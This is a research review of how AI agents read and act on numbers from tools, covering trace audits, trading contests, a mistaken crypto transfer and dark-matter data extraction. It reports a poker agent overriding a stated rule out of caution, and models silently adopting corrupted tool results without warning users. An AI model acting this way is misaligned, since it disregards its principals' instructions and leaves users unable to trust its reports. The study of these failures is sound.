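The study has more than ten million trials, but in about nine million of them a model answered an arithmetic problem without seeing any proposed value. The large number makes the estimates precise but doesn't make the models or tasks more varied. The main patterns are consistent, since the measured weight was below 1 in all 51 combinations of model and subject in the main comparison, ranging from 0.13 to 0.69. These results come from open-weight models that mostly had to answer at once, and the method needs answer probabilities that companies often don't release. It is unknown how well the equation describes the best agents of December 2026, which can reason for a long time before answering.

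One weight for each model and subject is also too simple, because models treat values from tools and users differently and so need a weight for each. A weight for one subject does not carry over to another. Llama-3.3-70B had a weight of 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on propositional constraints. It was more likely to adopt a wrong value from a tool than from a user on plain arithmetic, but less likely on word problems.

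The equation's accuracy varied between models. Kawada and Kellis fitted it without the values that were off by one and then used it to predict how often the models would adopt them. For Gemma-4-31B, the predicted rate was 20.6% and the actual rate was 23.9%, but for Qwen3-14B, the predicted rate was 69.1% and the actual rate was 34.5%. The equation also implies that models should adopt proposed values less often when their own answers are more spread out, but all nine models adopted them more often. The researchers think this is because answers are most spread out on hard problems, where models also rely more on help.

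The equation also handles repetition poorly. If each message added its own tilt, a tool that returned the same wrong number eight times would influence the model much more than one that returned it once. In practice, the extra copies made little difference, which is sensible because they contain no new information. The equation fitted two different messages better. As it predicted, the second added less than it would have alone.

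*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a fixed weight is enough. It told nine open-weight models how often an event occurs, then showed them 16 new observations and measured how far their predictions moved. The models resisted the new evidence to very different degrees on two questions that should have had the same answer, even though the stated rate was the same. On one question, none of the evidence moved the prediction, while on the other the rate carried the same weight as 54 observations. The rates weren't tool returns, but the result suggests that the probability of an answer doesn't fully determine how firmly a model holds it.

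The equation describes both over-reliance and ignored data. A model over-relies on a wrong return when the tilt is too large or the weight too low. It ignores a correct one when its preference for another answer, multiplied by the weight, exceeds the tilt. Suppose a model gives an outdated coin price of $1.00 a probability 10,000 times that of the correct $1.90, and the price service's tilt is 5. With a weight of 1, the log odds of the correct price are −9.2 + 5 = −4.2, so the model ignores it. With a weight of 0.4, they are −3.7 + 5 = 1.3, so the model accepts it.

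Low weights therefore make a model easier to mislead but also easier to correct. This fits *ClashEval*, where models often adopted wrong documents but rarely ignored correct ones. The equation is less useful for the motion sensors in *Authority Inversion* because it starts from a proposed answer. There, the model must interpret 14 raw features to get one, and the equation doesn't cover mistakes in that step.

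In the arithmetic study, all nine models adopted more wrong values from tools than from users, even though they couldn't write out a calculation in either case. Some of the difference must therefore come from how they treat the source, not just from tools stopping them from calculating. Raising the weight on the prior would reduce over-reliance only by making the models ignore more data, but raising the gain on their own checks could reduce both problems if the checks are accurate.

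## Audits of how agents reasoned from data

An agent that gives a wrong answer may have misread a number, or it may have read the number correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. The answer alone doesn't show which, so researchers audit reasoning traces. They read a sample, list the recurring mistakes, and mark which ones each trace contains. A study can produce thousands of long traces, so another language model, called the judge, usually does most of the marking. The researchers then compare its labels with people's labels on a small sample.

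### How far to trust the labels

People often disagree about what counts as a mistake. Cohen's kappa measures how well two people agree, after allowing for the agreement they would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An agreement rate that sounds high can correspond to a mediocre kappa. Suppose two people each mark 20% of traces as containing an error. If they marked at random, they would agree on 68% of the traces (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.56.

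An auditing model that knows the right answer can also overcount the agent's reasoning errors. Gopal and Krishnan (July 2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, audited a GPT-5.2 agent that diagnosed faults in cloud software. Their auditing model received the correct diagnosis and looked for a chain of evidence leading to it. If it found one, it classed the failure as a reasoning error; if not, it classed the data as ambiguous. The researchers point out that a model that knows the answer can build a chain that the evidence alone would not have singled out, so some ambiguous cases will count as reasoning errors.

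Results also depend on how researchers extract a conclusion from a model's reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, June 2026) checked whether poker agents' actions matched their stated conclusions. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 decisions it could interpret. When Haiku had to write its conclusion on a separate labelled line, the rate was 0.7%. The program had often mistaken an option mentioned in passing for the model's conclusion.

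Even a correctly labelled trace may leave out what drove the answer. Wang cites 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which irrelevant features of a prompt influenced models' answers but didn't appear in their explanations. Kawada and Kellis found a related problem in Llama-3.1-8B, whose stated assessment of a value followed its answer rather than guiding it.

Audits that cover only wrong answers miss cases where bad reasoning led to a correct answer. *DataTrace* (November 2026) cites a study of software agents in which, depending on the model, 0.5 to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests had reached the fix through chaotic or unverified steps. *Cloud-OpsBench* (March 2026) describes similar cases in fault diagnosis, where agents named the right fault after collecting incomplete evidence.

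### Time series as numbers and through code

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as hourly prices or a patient's heart rate. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, June 2026) tested two open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about time series, such as whether two series rise and fall together. The models received the numbers as text, a code tool for querying them, or both. The questions came from two standard sets, TimeSeriesExam (746 questions) and TSFU (2,000). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

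| Model and questions | Numbers only | Code only | Both | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, TimeSeriesExam | 65.3 | 70.4 | 78.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, TimeSeriesExam | 63.5 | 56.4 | 68.1 | 40.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, TSFU | 55.6 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 29.3 |

Models did best every time when they had both the numbers and code, much as code in the JSON tests was most accurate when the prompt also included the full tool return. Code alone helped gpt-oss-120b but not Qwen3-Next-80B, which the researchers consider weak at coding. The scores for numbers alone partly reflect a limit on output length, which gpt-oss-120b hit on 26.8% of the TimeSeriesExam questions with only the numbers, compared with 4.2% with only code.

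The benefit of seeing the numbers depended on the question. On TSFU, gpt-oss-120b found anomalies more often from the numbers alone (74.0%) than with code alone (65.0%), and seeing the numbers also made it better at spotting abrupt changes. Code was better for questions that need a formal test, such as whether a series keeps the same statistical properties over time (46.0% against 28.0%). A likely reason is that a program outputs only what the model wrote it to compute, while a list of numbers may contain something the model wouldn't have written code to check.

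The researchers then used a judge to label the traces. The percentages are out of all answers, right and wrong, across both models and both question sets.

| Label | Numbers only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood a key concept | 40 | 32 | 31 |
| Chose an unsuitable strategy | 33 | 10 | 9 |
| Suitable strategy, wrong method or threshold | 7 | 24 | 19 |
| Made an unsupported assumption | 40 | 35 | 29 |
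| Misinterpreted a computed result | 40 | 33 | 32 |
| Answered on too little evidence | 47 | 30 | 25 |
| Coding mistake that affected the result | – | 4 | 3 |
| Invented a number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rechtorík and colleagues conclude that coding agents fail mainly by misinterpreting what their code returns. In one example, the agent had to say how the period of a square wave, a signal that jumps between two levels, changed over 1,024 points. It looked for sign changes in the values, found none in the second half, and decided that the wave had stopped. But a wave can jump between two positive levels without changing sign, and the judge noted that the agent had overlooked a later change in the pattern.

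The agent's code found the sign changes correctly, and the agent read the output correctly. The agent's error was to treat a correct number as the answer to a question that the number was not enough to answer. This is not misreading as this report defines it.

The table supports the general conclusion, since coding mistakes were rare and calculation therefore can't explain many of the failures. But agents working from the numbers alone misinterpreted results at least as often as agents that wrote code, so code doesn't seem to cause the misinterpretation. Writing code mostly removes a different problem, the choice of an unsuitable strategy.

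The labels are also rough. Two of the researchers labelled 36 examples independently, with a kappa of only 0.565. The judge agreed with the manual labels 90.3% of the time, but that figure isn't corrected for chance agreement. For a mistake that occurs in 4% of answers, a judge that never reported it would agree 96% of the time. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, one of the two models under study, and the researchers chose it because it scored best of five options on the same 36 examples.

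The judge also saw the correct answer. With numbers only, it labelled 40% of answers as misinterpreting a result, and 41% of answers were wrong. These rates were 33% and 37% with code only, and 32% and 31% with both. The label may therefore often mean little more than that the agent calculated something and answered incorrectly.

### Correct output that models set aside

*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, April 2026) found that models solving mathematics problems made the opposite mistake and relied too little on their code. The study covered open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, all trained to write and run Python while reasoning. A judge model audited more than 32,000 of their answers. In 40 to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted its code's output, and in more than half of these conflicts the model followed its reasoning.

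The researchers call an error "Tool Ignored" when the tool's output was correct but the model disregarded it and answered wrongly. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four question sets. In one case, the model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning.

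That example is a clear case of ignored data, but the judge's instructions were looser than the definition. For each wrong answer, the judge had to decide whether the code's output was correct, "including correct answer and correct thinking", but not whether the output contained the final answer or whether the model had rejected it. If the code got an intermediate step right and the model made a mistake later, the judge could still apply the label. The researchers don't report checking these labels against human labels, so the 15% figure may be too high.

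The figure is also a share of wrong answers, not of all answers. SimpleTIR-32B, one of the models in the study, answered 85.2% of the MATH-500 questions correctly. If 15% of its errors there were cases of Tool Ignored, they would make up only 2.2% of its answers.

The share also doesn't show how often a model rejects correct output. Suppose a model gets 180 of 1,000 questions wrong, and its code returns the right answer to 800 of the 1,000. If 15% of the errors are cases of Tool Ignored, the model rejected correct output in 27 of those 800 cases, or 3.4%. An audit of errors leaves out almost every case in which the model accepted a correct final result, because it nearly always gets those questions right.

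Tool Ignored covers only errors in which the tool's output was right. With the corrupted code executor, models adopted 35.5% of mildly wrong results on average, but that rate covers only runs in which the output was wrong. This difference explains much of the contrast between the two findings, and a single model could easily show both patterns.

The kind of code probably matters too. The models wrote their own code in both studies, but there was more reason to doubt the code written by the mathematics models. The code for 12.5 × 20 nearly copies the question, while a competition problem may take a page of reasoning before the model can write the code. If that reasoning contains a mistake, the mistake carries over into the code, and the executor returns an exact answer to the wrong problem, which the model is right to reject. The reasoning also gives the model its own answer to compare with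 the output, which it lacks when it sends a logarithm straight to the executor.

The instructions also differed. Yang and colleagues told models to use the executor to solve the problem. SimpleTIR-32B and its smaller version were told in their prompt that they could choose whether to believe the output.

### A remedy based on confidence in the code

Xu and colleagues propose a way to decide when a model should believe its code. As the model writes each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. The method takes the highest of these probabilities at each of the *n* tokens in the code and calculates their geometric mean:

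confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If the confidence is at least 0.96, the method adds a sentence to the model's reasoning telling it to believe the result. If it is lower, the added sentence suggests improving the code or reconsidering the reasoning. The rationale is that a model writes code more confidently when it has reasoned the problem through. A separate model trained to grade reasoning steps supports this, since it gave higher grades to the reasoning that came before confident code.

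Across five sets of mathematics questions, the method raised the average accuracy of eight models by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. The four models with 7 billion parameters improved by 10.3 to 16.6 points on one set, Minerva, but by only 1.1 to 3.0 points on MATH-500.

Accuracy fell considerably when the researchers set the threshold so low that they always told the model to believe the tool. A very high threshold also lowered accuracy, while values from 0.93 to 0.98 worked about equally well. The researchers tested the thresholds on the same five question sets, which may make the results look slightly better than they should, but three of the models also improved on a newer set, AIME 2025.

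An average over tokens can hide a single bad choice. If one token in a block of 100 has a probability of 0.80 and the rest have 0.99, the average confidence is still about 0.99, even though that one token might be the choice between two formulas.

The method also measures confidence in the code but doesn't check the number it returns. With the corrupted executor, a model would write the code for 12.5 × 20 with high confidence, so the method would presumably favor accepting the incorrect result, 300. It could reduce ignored data in mathematics but increase over-reliance wherever the tool itself is faulty. Like Kawada and Kellis's equation, it works only with models that provide these probabilities.

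### A poker rule that caution overrode

An agent can also get all its numbers right and still not act on them. Wang tested this in Texas Hold'em poker by having Claude Haiku 4.5 write down each step of a decision. Haiku first estimated its chance of winning and then the pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by the pot including that cost. If staying in costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10 ÷ 60, or 0.167. Haiku then restated the prompt's rule, which was to fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call, which means paying to stay in without raising.

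In one poker hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule was to raise whenever the chance of winning was above 0.217. Haiku called instead, citing its hand's "marginal strength" against several opponents.

Of 1,928 decisions with complete steps, 731 differed from a reference action, which was computed in a simulation using a similar rule. Wang could classify 653 of these errors. In 37.8% of them, Haiku's estimate of its chances was too far off, and another 28.8% were close calls. In the other 218 (33.4%), Haiku's estimates were plausible and it stated the rule correctly, but its decision didn't follow from them. These 218 made up 11.3% of all decisions with complete steps.

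In 99.5% of the 218 departures from the rule, Haiku was more cautious than the rule. If it had simply been bad at comparing two numbers, some of its mistakes should have been less cautious. Part of the imbalance comes from the rule itself, because when it requires a raise, any other action is more cautious. But the decisions weren't close, as Haiku's estimate was on average 0.19 above the rule's threshold for raising.

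In a second run, some of the agents were also told to apply the rule mechanically and not to comment on the quality of the hand. This cut the share of decisions that broke the rule from 13.9% to 6.8%. Even without this instruction, DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the rule much less often, in 8.4% of its classifiable errors and 3.1% of its decisions.

Haiku's numbers were its own estimates, not tool returns, so this isn't ignored data as defined here. A cautious player might also have good reasons to depart from such a crude rule. The case is still a warning for anyone who gives an agent a numerical limit, such as selling when a price falls below a set level. The agent may read the price and state the limit correctly, then decide against acting. An ordinary program can compare the price with the limit instead.

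### Evidence and arithmetic in cloud diagnosis

A fault in one part of a cloud application can set off alerts in many others, and an agent has to trace those alerts back to the cause. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, January 2026) tested six open-weight models of 3 to 104 billion parameters on 300 faults in two applications. A program first turned the raw data into alerts, for example when a measurement was more than three standard deviations from its average. The models then proposed three possible causes, either in a single pass or after using tools to explore a map of the system. Some of the agents with tools decided one step at a time, and others planned first.

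Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, included the right component and fault type among its three proposals for at most 36% of faults in one application and 9% in the other. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 traces for 16 kinds of mistake. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its labelled traces and report a kappa of 0.92. The table gives the percentage of traces with each of seven mistakes.

| Mistake | Single pass | Tools, step by step | Tools, plan first |
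|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or adding-up error | 5.2 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Misinterpreted what a measurement means | 31.1 | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Cited evidence that didn't exist | 51.8 | 44.1 | 45.1 |
| Chose evidence arbitrarily | 27.9 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Had too little evidence for a claim | 85.3 | 85.1 | 69.8 |
| Kept a belief that later evidence contradicted | 0.1 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Settled too early on one explanation | 3.5 | 23.8 | 18.0 |

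Arithmetic errors were rare, although the program that produced the alerts had already done most of the calculating. Misinterpreted measurements, which a calculator can't correct, were far more common. A model might mistake a high value for a low one, or a running total for a current level. If a service reports 10,000 errors, it matters a great deal whether they happened in the last minute or since the service started.

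The task partly explains the highest rates in the table. The models had to propose three causes even when they had evidence for only one, and a trace received a label if any of the three had the problem. The researchers noticed that models often stretched the evidence to propose a second and third cause. Traces with weak evidence even had more correct diagnoses, because the same trace could contain both a bad proposal and a good one.

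Other mistakes were more strongly associated with wrong diagnoses. When an agent settled too early on one explanation, chose evidence arbitrarily, kept a contradicted belief or repeated the same reasoning, its trace was at least 45% less likely to contain the right diagnosis. The audit doesn't show whether these habits caused the failures, since a difficult fault could produce both muddled reasoning and a wrong answer.

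Riddell and colleagues tested the effect of the data more directly by removing one type of alert at a time and running the models again. Removing the alerts based on measurements typically lowered the models' accuracy in locating the fault by 7 to 15 points. The share of fully correct diagnoses often rose, by as much as 7 points, when they removed alerts about calls between services. Those alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models tended to fixate on them and overlook other connections between components.

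All six models are much weaker than the best models of December 2026, but stronger models have had similar trouble. The GPT-5.2 agent that Gopal and Krishnan audited solved only 11 of 78 cases in one deployment of an online shop, the harder of the two applications. They also summarise a 2026 study in which Kim and colleagues ran five models of differing ability on the same benchmark and found that the most common mistakes persisted in all of them.

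Gopal and Krishnan then tested whether their audit had found anything useful. They turned the audit's reports on another deployment of the shop into rules for telling faults apart, and gave these to the agent along with the same evidence as before. This raised the number of cases it solved to 28 of 78. Rules written by hand raised it to 19, and rules that a model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements raised it to 15. An auditor that had invented explanations to fit the known answers would be unlikely to produce rules that work on new cases. However, the two deployments share the same structure and types of fault, so the rules may not help with a different application.

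## Failures in working systems

Most of the failures described so far happened in tests that researchers had designed to provoke them. Some agents have also made mistakes with numbers while handling real money or scientific data. We can't tell from these cases how often agents fail this way, because nobody counts the trades and transfers that went smoothly. When the logs are private or missing, it can also be hard to find the cause.

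### Prices read backwards

In October 2025, Nof1, a company that studies how AI behaves in financial markets, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. The contest, Alpha Arena, ran until 3 November. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price rising or falling, often with borrowed money.

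Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how a program sent each model a new prompt every two or three minutes with recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account. The models had no news, no tools and no record of their earlier decisions. The numbers weren't strictly tool returns, but the models faced the same task of interpreting numbers written as text. Each model replied with an order that included the coin, the quantity and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss.

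Early versions of the prompt listed the data from newest to oldest. Notes in the prompt explained this, but several models still read the lists as oldest to newest. The error went away when Nof1 reversed the lists. This happened during trial runs, and the live contest seems to have used the oldest-to-newest order throughout. A prompt from its second day includes a note in capital letters that all the series run in that order.

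The ten bitcoin prices in that prompt rise by $256 in about half an hour, from $107,726.50 to $107,982.50. A model that read them backwards would see a fall of the same size. The prompt also gave the current price on a separate line, and it matches the last price in the list, so a model could have worked out the order by comparing the two. If the early prompts also had that line, the models that misread them failed to make this simple check.

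Nof1 thinks the models read lists as running from oldest to newest by default, and the failure of the written notes supports this. Experiments with rearranged tables also showed that order alone can change a model's answers. But Nof1 doesn't give the number of misread prompts, name the models that misread them or describe any trades that resulted. It also revised the prompt many times before the launch, so its evidence for the remedy is a before-and-after comparison rather than a controlled test.

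### Other trouble with the trading data

The early prompts also used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. Until Nof1 defined the terms, the models sometimes guessed the meaning correctly and sometimes couldn't decide what to do. Nof1 argues that a reliable agent should make a clear assumption and carry on. That is reasonable in a contest, where the agent has nobody to ask, but an agent that manages a user's savings should probably check which figure it is using.

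Some of the numbers that caused trouble came from the models themselves, because the prompt returned each model's exit plan to it. In a trial run, the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B planned to take a 0.5% profit but miscalculated the target price as 4,477.47. It had bought at 4,463.70, so that target was only 0.3% higher, and the correct one was about 4,486. The model later detected the mismatch and kept its position instead of taking the profit.

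In a trace from the live contest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to have mistaken the units of a moving average. It wrote that the price of ether was above its "20-day moving average". Nof1 prints only bitcoin's part of the prompt, but all the coins shared a template, and the 20-period averages there cover either 20 three-minute intervals (one hour) or 20 four-hour intervals (a little over three days). The mistake probably did no harm, since Claude bought bitcoin that time, but someone who checked only the digits in the trace would miss it.

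### Profit as a measure of skill

Four of the six models lost money. GPT-5 did worst, losing 63% of its funds, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money by late October but finished with only small gains.

In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) tested whether the October profits required any skill. He simulated traders that bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and about as often as the models. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had at that point. Alpha Arena had six contestants, so if they had traded randomly and independently, the chance that at least one would do this well would be about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). The models traded the same coins on the same data, so the true chance is lower, but luck could still easily explain the best model's result. Ross found that by the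 end of the contest, no model had done better than random trading.

On 19 October, Claude borrowed against an account worth $10,259 to buy about $67,000 of bitcoin. By early the next morning the price had risen 2.6%, giving Claude a paper profit of $1,756, or 17% of the account. A fall of 1.5% would have triggered an automatic sale at a loss of about $1,000. With bets this large relative to the account, luck with a few ordinary price movements can decide a 17-day contest.

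The losses are also poor evidence that models misread numbers. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes Zhang, one of the organisers, as saying that language models handle numerical time series badly and that the team intentionally gave them nothing else. That may be true, but no model in the contest received the same information in another form, so the results can't show whether it is. A model that reads a price list backwards can still make money if the market happens to change direction. Nof1 acknowledges most of these limits and warns that the rankings changed from one trial run to the next.

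### Fifty-two million tokens for a stranger

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and an account on the social network X. Strangers created a joke currency, LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and put about 5% of all its tokens into the agent's wallet. When people begged it for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send it to them and then mock them in public.

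On 22 February, an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent tried to send LOBSTAR worth roughly that much, but sent 52,439,283 tokens (Chloe, 2026, *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*).

Onlookers suspected a decimal error, an explanation Chloe also describes. On this account, the agent meant to send about 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many. It may have misinterpreted the token's decimal places, which would be a misreading of scale, or software may have garbled the number's format.

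Pash, writing as pashpashpash, gave a different explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's previous session had crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit. Its software, OpenClaw, normally prompts an agent to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but a crash doesn't trigger that step. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent recovered its habits but didn't learn that it already held a huge number of tokens.

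When the request came, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them. If this account is right, the wallet returned the correct balance and the agent read it correctly, but mistook the total for the amount it had just bought. The coding agent in the audit of time-series reasoning made a similar mistake when it took a correct count of sign changes as proof that a wave had stopped.

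### Testing the two explanations

If Pash's explanation is right, the agent must have sent everything it held, but if the decimal theory is right, a thousandth of the transfer should have been worth about 4 SOL.

The accounts agree on the first prediction. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* and Godbole's *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (2026) both report that the agent sent its entire holding. The agent said the same in a post that ForkLog (2026) reproduces. These accounts may not be independent, but the blockchain is public, so a false claim about the balance would have been easy to expose.

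The second prediction depends on the prices of SOL and LOBSTAR. Stocktwits listed SOL at about $80 to $83 around that time, which makes 4 SOL worth $320 to $334, and Pash gives $320. The price of LOBSTAR is harder to determine because it was changing quickly. The table compares three valuations with Pash's $320.

| Source of the valuation | All the tokens sent | A thousandth of them | Compared with $320 |
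|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's post: "a quarter million dollars" | $250,000 | $250 | 22% less |
| The transaction as the agent displayed it, in Godbole's report | $441,788 | $442 | 38% more |
| The market price the next morning, $0.01099 per token | $576,000 | $576 | 80% more |

A thousandth of the transfer would have been worth $320 at about 0.61 cents per token, a price between the first two valuations. The decimal theory therefore matches the amount only roughly. Godbole's figures support the higher valuation. The price had risen 32% in the 24 hours before his report, so at the start of that period, some ten hours before the transfer, it was about 0.83 cents. At that price, $320 would have bought about 38,000 tokens, not 52,439.

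The size of the holding is much stronger evidence. Under the decimal theory, the agent chose an amount based on the price of SOL, mistakenly multiplied it by 1,000, and arrived at exactly the number of tokens in its wallet, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. Software that reduced an oversized order to the available balance could also produce this result, but neither Chloe nor Pash mentions any. Pash's explanation requires no coincidence and is probably right about what the agent did with the balance.

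The arithmetic supports Pash less strongly on why the agent made the mistake. He blames the lost memory, but he also writes that the agent read transcripts of its earlier sessions and saw itself buying tokens. Those sessions had included balance checks, so the information may have been available to it. Even without that information, the agent could have noticed the problem from the price. It had just spent about $300, and if that had bought 52 million tokens, each would have cost less than 1/700 of the market price under any of the valuations in the table. Pash doesn't name the language model that the agent ran on. He also doesn't publish the tool calls or the reasoning trace, so readers can't tell whether the agent wrote down its assumption about the purchase or Pash inferred it afterwards.

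The agent itself posted an even less useful explanation, that it had tried to send "four dollars", not 4 SOL. A thousandfold error would have turned four dollars into $4,000, which is far from any estimate of the transfer's value.

### What the transfer cost, and how others recorded it

The headline figures overstate the loss. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* puts the tokens' value at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and over $420,000 later. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, because there weren't enough buyers for so many tokens. The publicity also increased trading in LOBSTAR, and the agent's wallet earned fees from those trades. Pash reports that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, far more than he had put in. Godbole notes that some X users suspected a publicity stunt.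 The financial benefit is a possible motive, but it doesn't show that anyone planned the transfer.

Even a widely publicized case like this one can be recorded with the wrong cause. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. The OECD's AI-written summary, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), attributes the loss to the agent misinterpreting a request for a small donation. According to Pash, the agent understood the request but misinterpreted its own balance.

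This makes it harder to estimate how often agents mishandle numbers. A researcher who searched the monitor for misread balances could easily miss the Lobstar Wilde case. If nobody notices that an agent sent the wrong amount, the error may not appear in the monitor at all. Even a complete list of failures wouldn't give a failure rate without the number of successful transfers.

### Square roots in a database of dark matter limits

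Yuan and Ramanathan came closer to measuring a rate, because they could compare their system's output with curves that people had already checked. Their subject is dark matter, the unseen material that physicists infer from its gravity. An experiment that looks for a dark matter particle and doesn't find it can still publish a limit. For each possible mass of the particle, the limit gives the strongest coupling (interaction with ordinary matter) that the result still allows.

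The public repository AxionLimits collects more than 600 of these limits, and one volunteer does most of the work. The limits usually appear as curves in figures, and papers plot the same physics in different ways. One might show a coupling *g*, another *g*² and a third a particle's lifetime. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to read the papers, converts the curves to the repository's standard quantities and proposes updates for an expert to review.

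The system first used a fixed pipeline, in which models and ordinary programs each performed set steps. One paper plotted the square of a coupling to electrons, but the repository uses the coupling itself, so the values had to be converted by taking the square root. The pipeline left this partly to the model. Sometimes the model took the root and the conversion program took it again. At other times neither did, because each step left it to the other.

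Suppose the figure shows the square of the coupling as 10⁻¹⁶, so the coupling is 10⁻⁸. If the square root is never taken, the repository receives 10⁻¹⁶, too small by eight powers of ten. If it is taken twice, the repository receives 10⁻⁴, too large by four. Either way, the system produced a useless number even though it had read the curve correctly. Yuan and Ramanathan put both errors at about eight powers of ten, but for any single value, a missing root puts the result off by twice as many powers of ten as an extra one.

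The first check they introduced assigns all conversions to one part of the pipeline. The model must return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity they represent. A program then looks up that quantity in a reviewed list of conversions and applies the right one once. If the model marks the values as already in the standard form but the figure's axis label shows otherwise, the program follows the axis label. With this check in place, the extracted curve for the same paper typically differed from the repository's by only about 10%.

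But the model could still take the square root and wrongly report that it hadn't. The second check therefore tests whether the values are a plausible size for the quantity the model named. Squares of very small numbers are far smaller than the numbers themselves, so a value's size usually shows which of the two it is. If the model labels a value of about 10⁻⁸ as a square when squares should be nearer 10⁻¹⁶, the program treats the label as wrong and doesn't take another root. In one case, this kept a reading within about 15% of the repository's curve and avoided an error of six orders of magnitude.

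In the version of the pipeline that used Claude Opus 4.8, three papers triggered the second check. The values for two ended up within a factor of 1.6 of the reference, while the third was still wrong by a factor of about 2,500 because of a separate mistake in reading the curve. The check works well here because a missing or extra root changes the value so much. It wouldn't catch a value that was 20% too high, and it couldn't distinguish a number close to 1 from its square.

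Yuan and Ramanathan also compare curves taken from figures with values stated in the text. In a run with Claude Fable 5, this comparison rejected 26 candidate curves, and checks of units and conventions sent 20 papers to human review. These counts don't show how often the checks rejected a correct curve. The researchers add that telling a model to be careful doesn't enforce any of these checks.

### An agent that does its own conversions

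Despite the two checks, the same study gives a reason to think that models should sometimes convert units themselves. Yuan and Ramanathan built a second version in which an agent chooses how to read each paper, writes its own code, converts the values without the pipeline's conversion rules, and checks the result against other information in the paper.

They tested both versions on 329 papers whose limits were already in the repository. They counted an extraction as successful if its mass range closely matched the repository's and at least 90% of the compared values agreed within a factor of two. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, for the curves they could compare.

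| Model | Agent | Fixed pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 52.6 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 | 16.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 3.4 |

Part of the agent's advantage came from handling conversions that the pipeline missed. For one search that reported a decay rate, the pipeline stated the equation for calculating the coupling but didn't apply it to the values, while the agent did. The scoring program also looked for curves whose values were the wrong size for the quantity named. It overrode the stated quantity in seven of 261 comparisons for the Fable 5 pipeline and in none for any of the agents. The agents were also better at reading figures, and the study compares whole workflows, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the conversions.

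With Fable 5, 79.4% of the agent's extractions met the requirement on values alone, so the low success rates don't mean that the agent got half of its numbers wrong. Many of the other extractions failed because they covered a different range of masses from the repository's curve. That isn't always an error, since the repository sometimes combines several papers or extends a limit beyond what a figure shows.

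The test can also miss conversion errors. Before comparing two curves, the scoring program converts both to the same quantity. If it multiplies both by the same wrong factor, the difference between them stays the same and the extraction still passes. Yuan and Ramanathan therefore checked the factors separately against the repository's code and the physics literature.

The pipeline has been processing new papers since summer 2026, but an expert must approve each proposal, and none has entered the public repository.

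## What an overseer can see and which checks help

The expert who approves entries for the dark matter repository can compare each curve with the paper it came from. Most people who oversee an agent see much less. A user normally gets only the final answer, and a developer may also get a summary of the reasoning. Someone who runs an open-weight model can read the full trace and inspect the network.

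### The answer, the summary and the full trace

Final answers rarely warn the user about a corrupted tool return. Yang and colleagues checked 25,659 answers in which a model had adopted a corrupted return from web search or the code executor, and only 1,085 (4.2%) contained a warning about it. Muse-Glimmer-30B gave 727 of those warnings, all about searches, and without that model the rate drops to 1.5%. For the code executor alone, the rate was 1.6%. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini gave no warnings in 1,836 answers based on wrong calculations.

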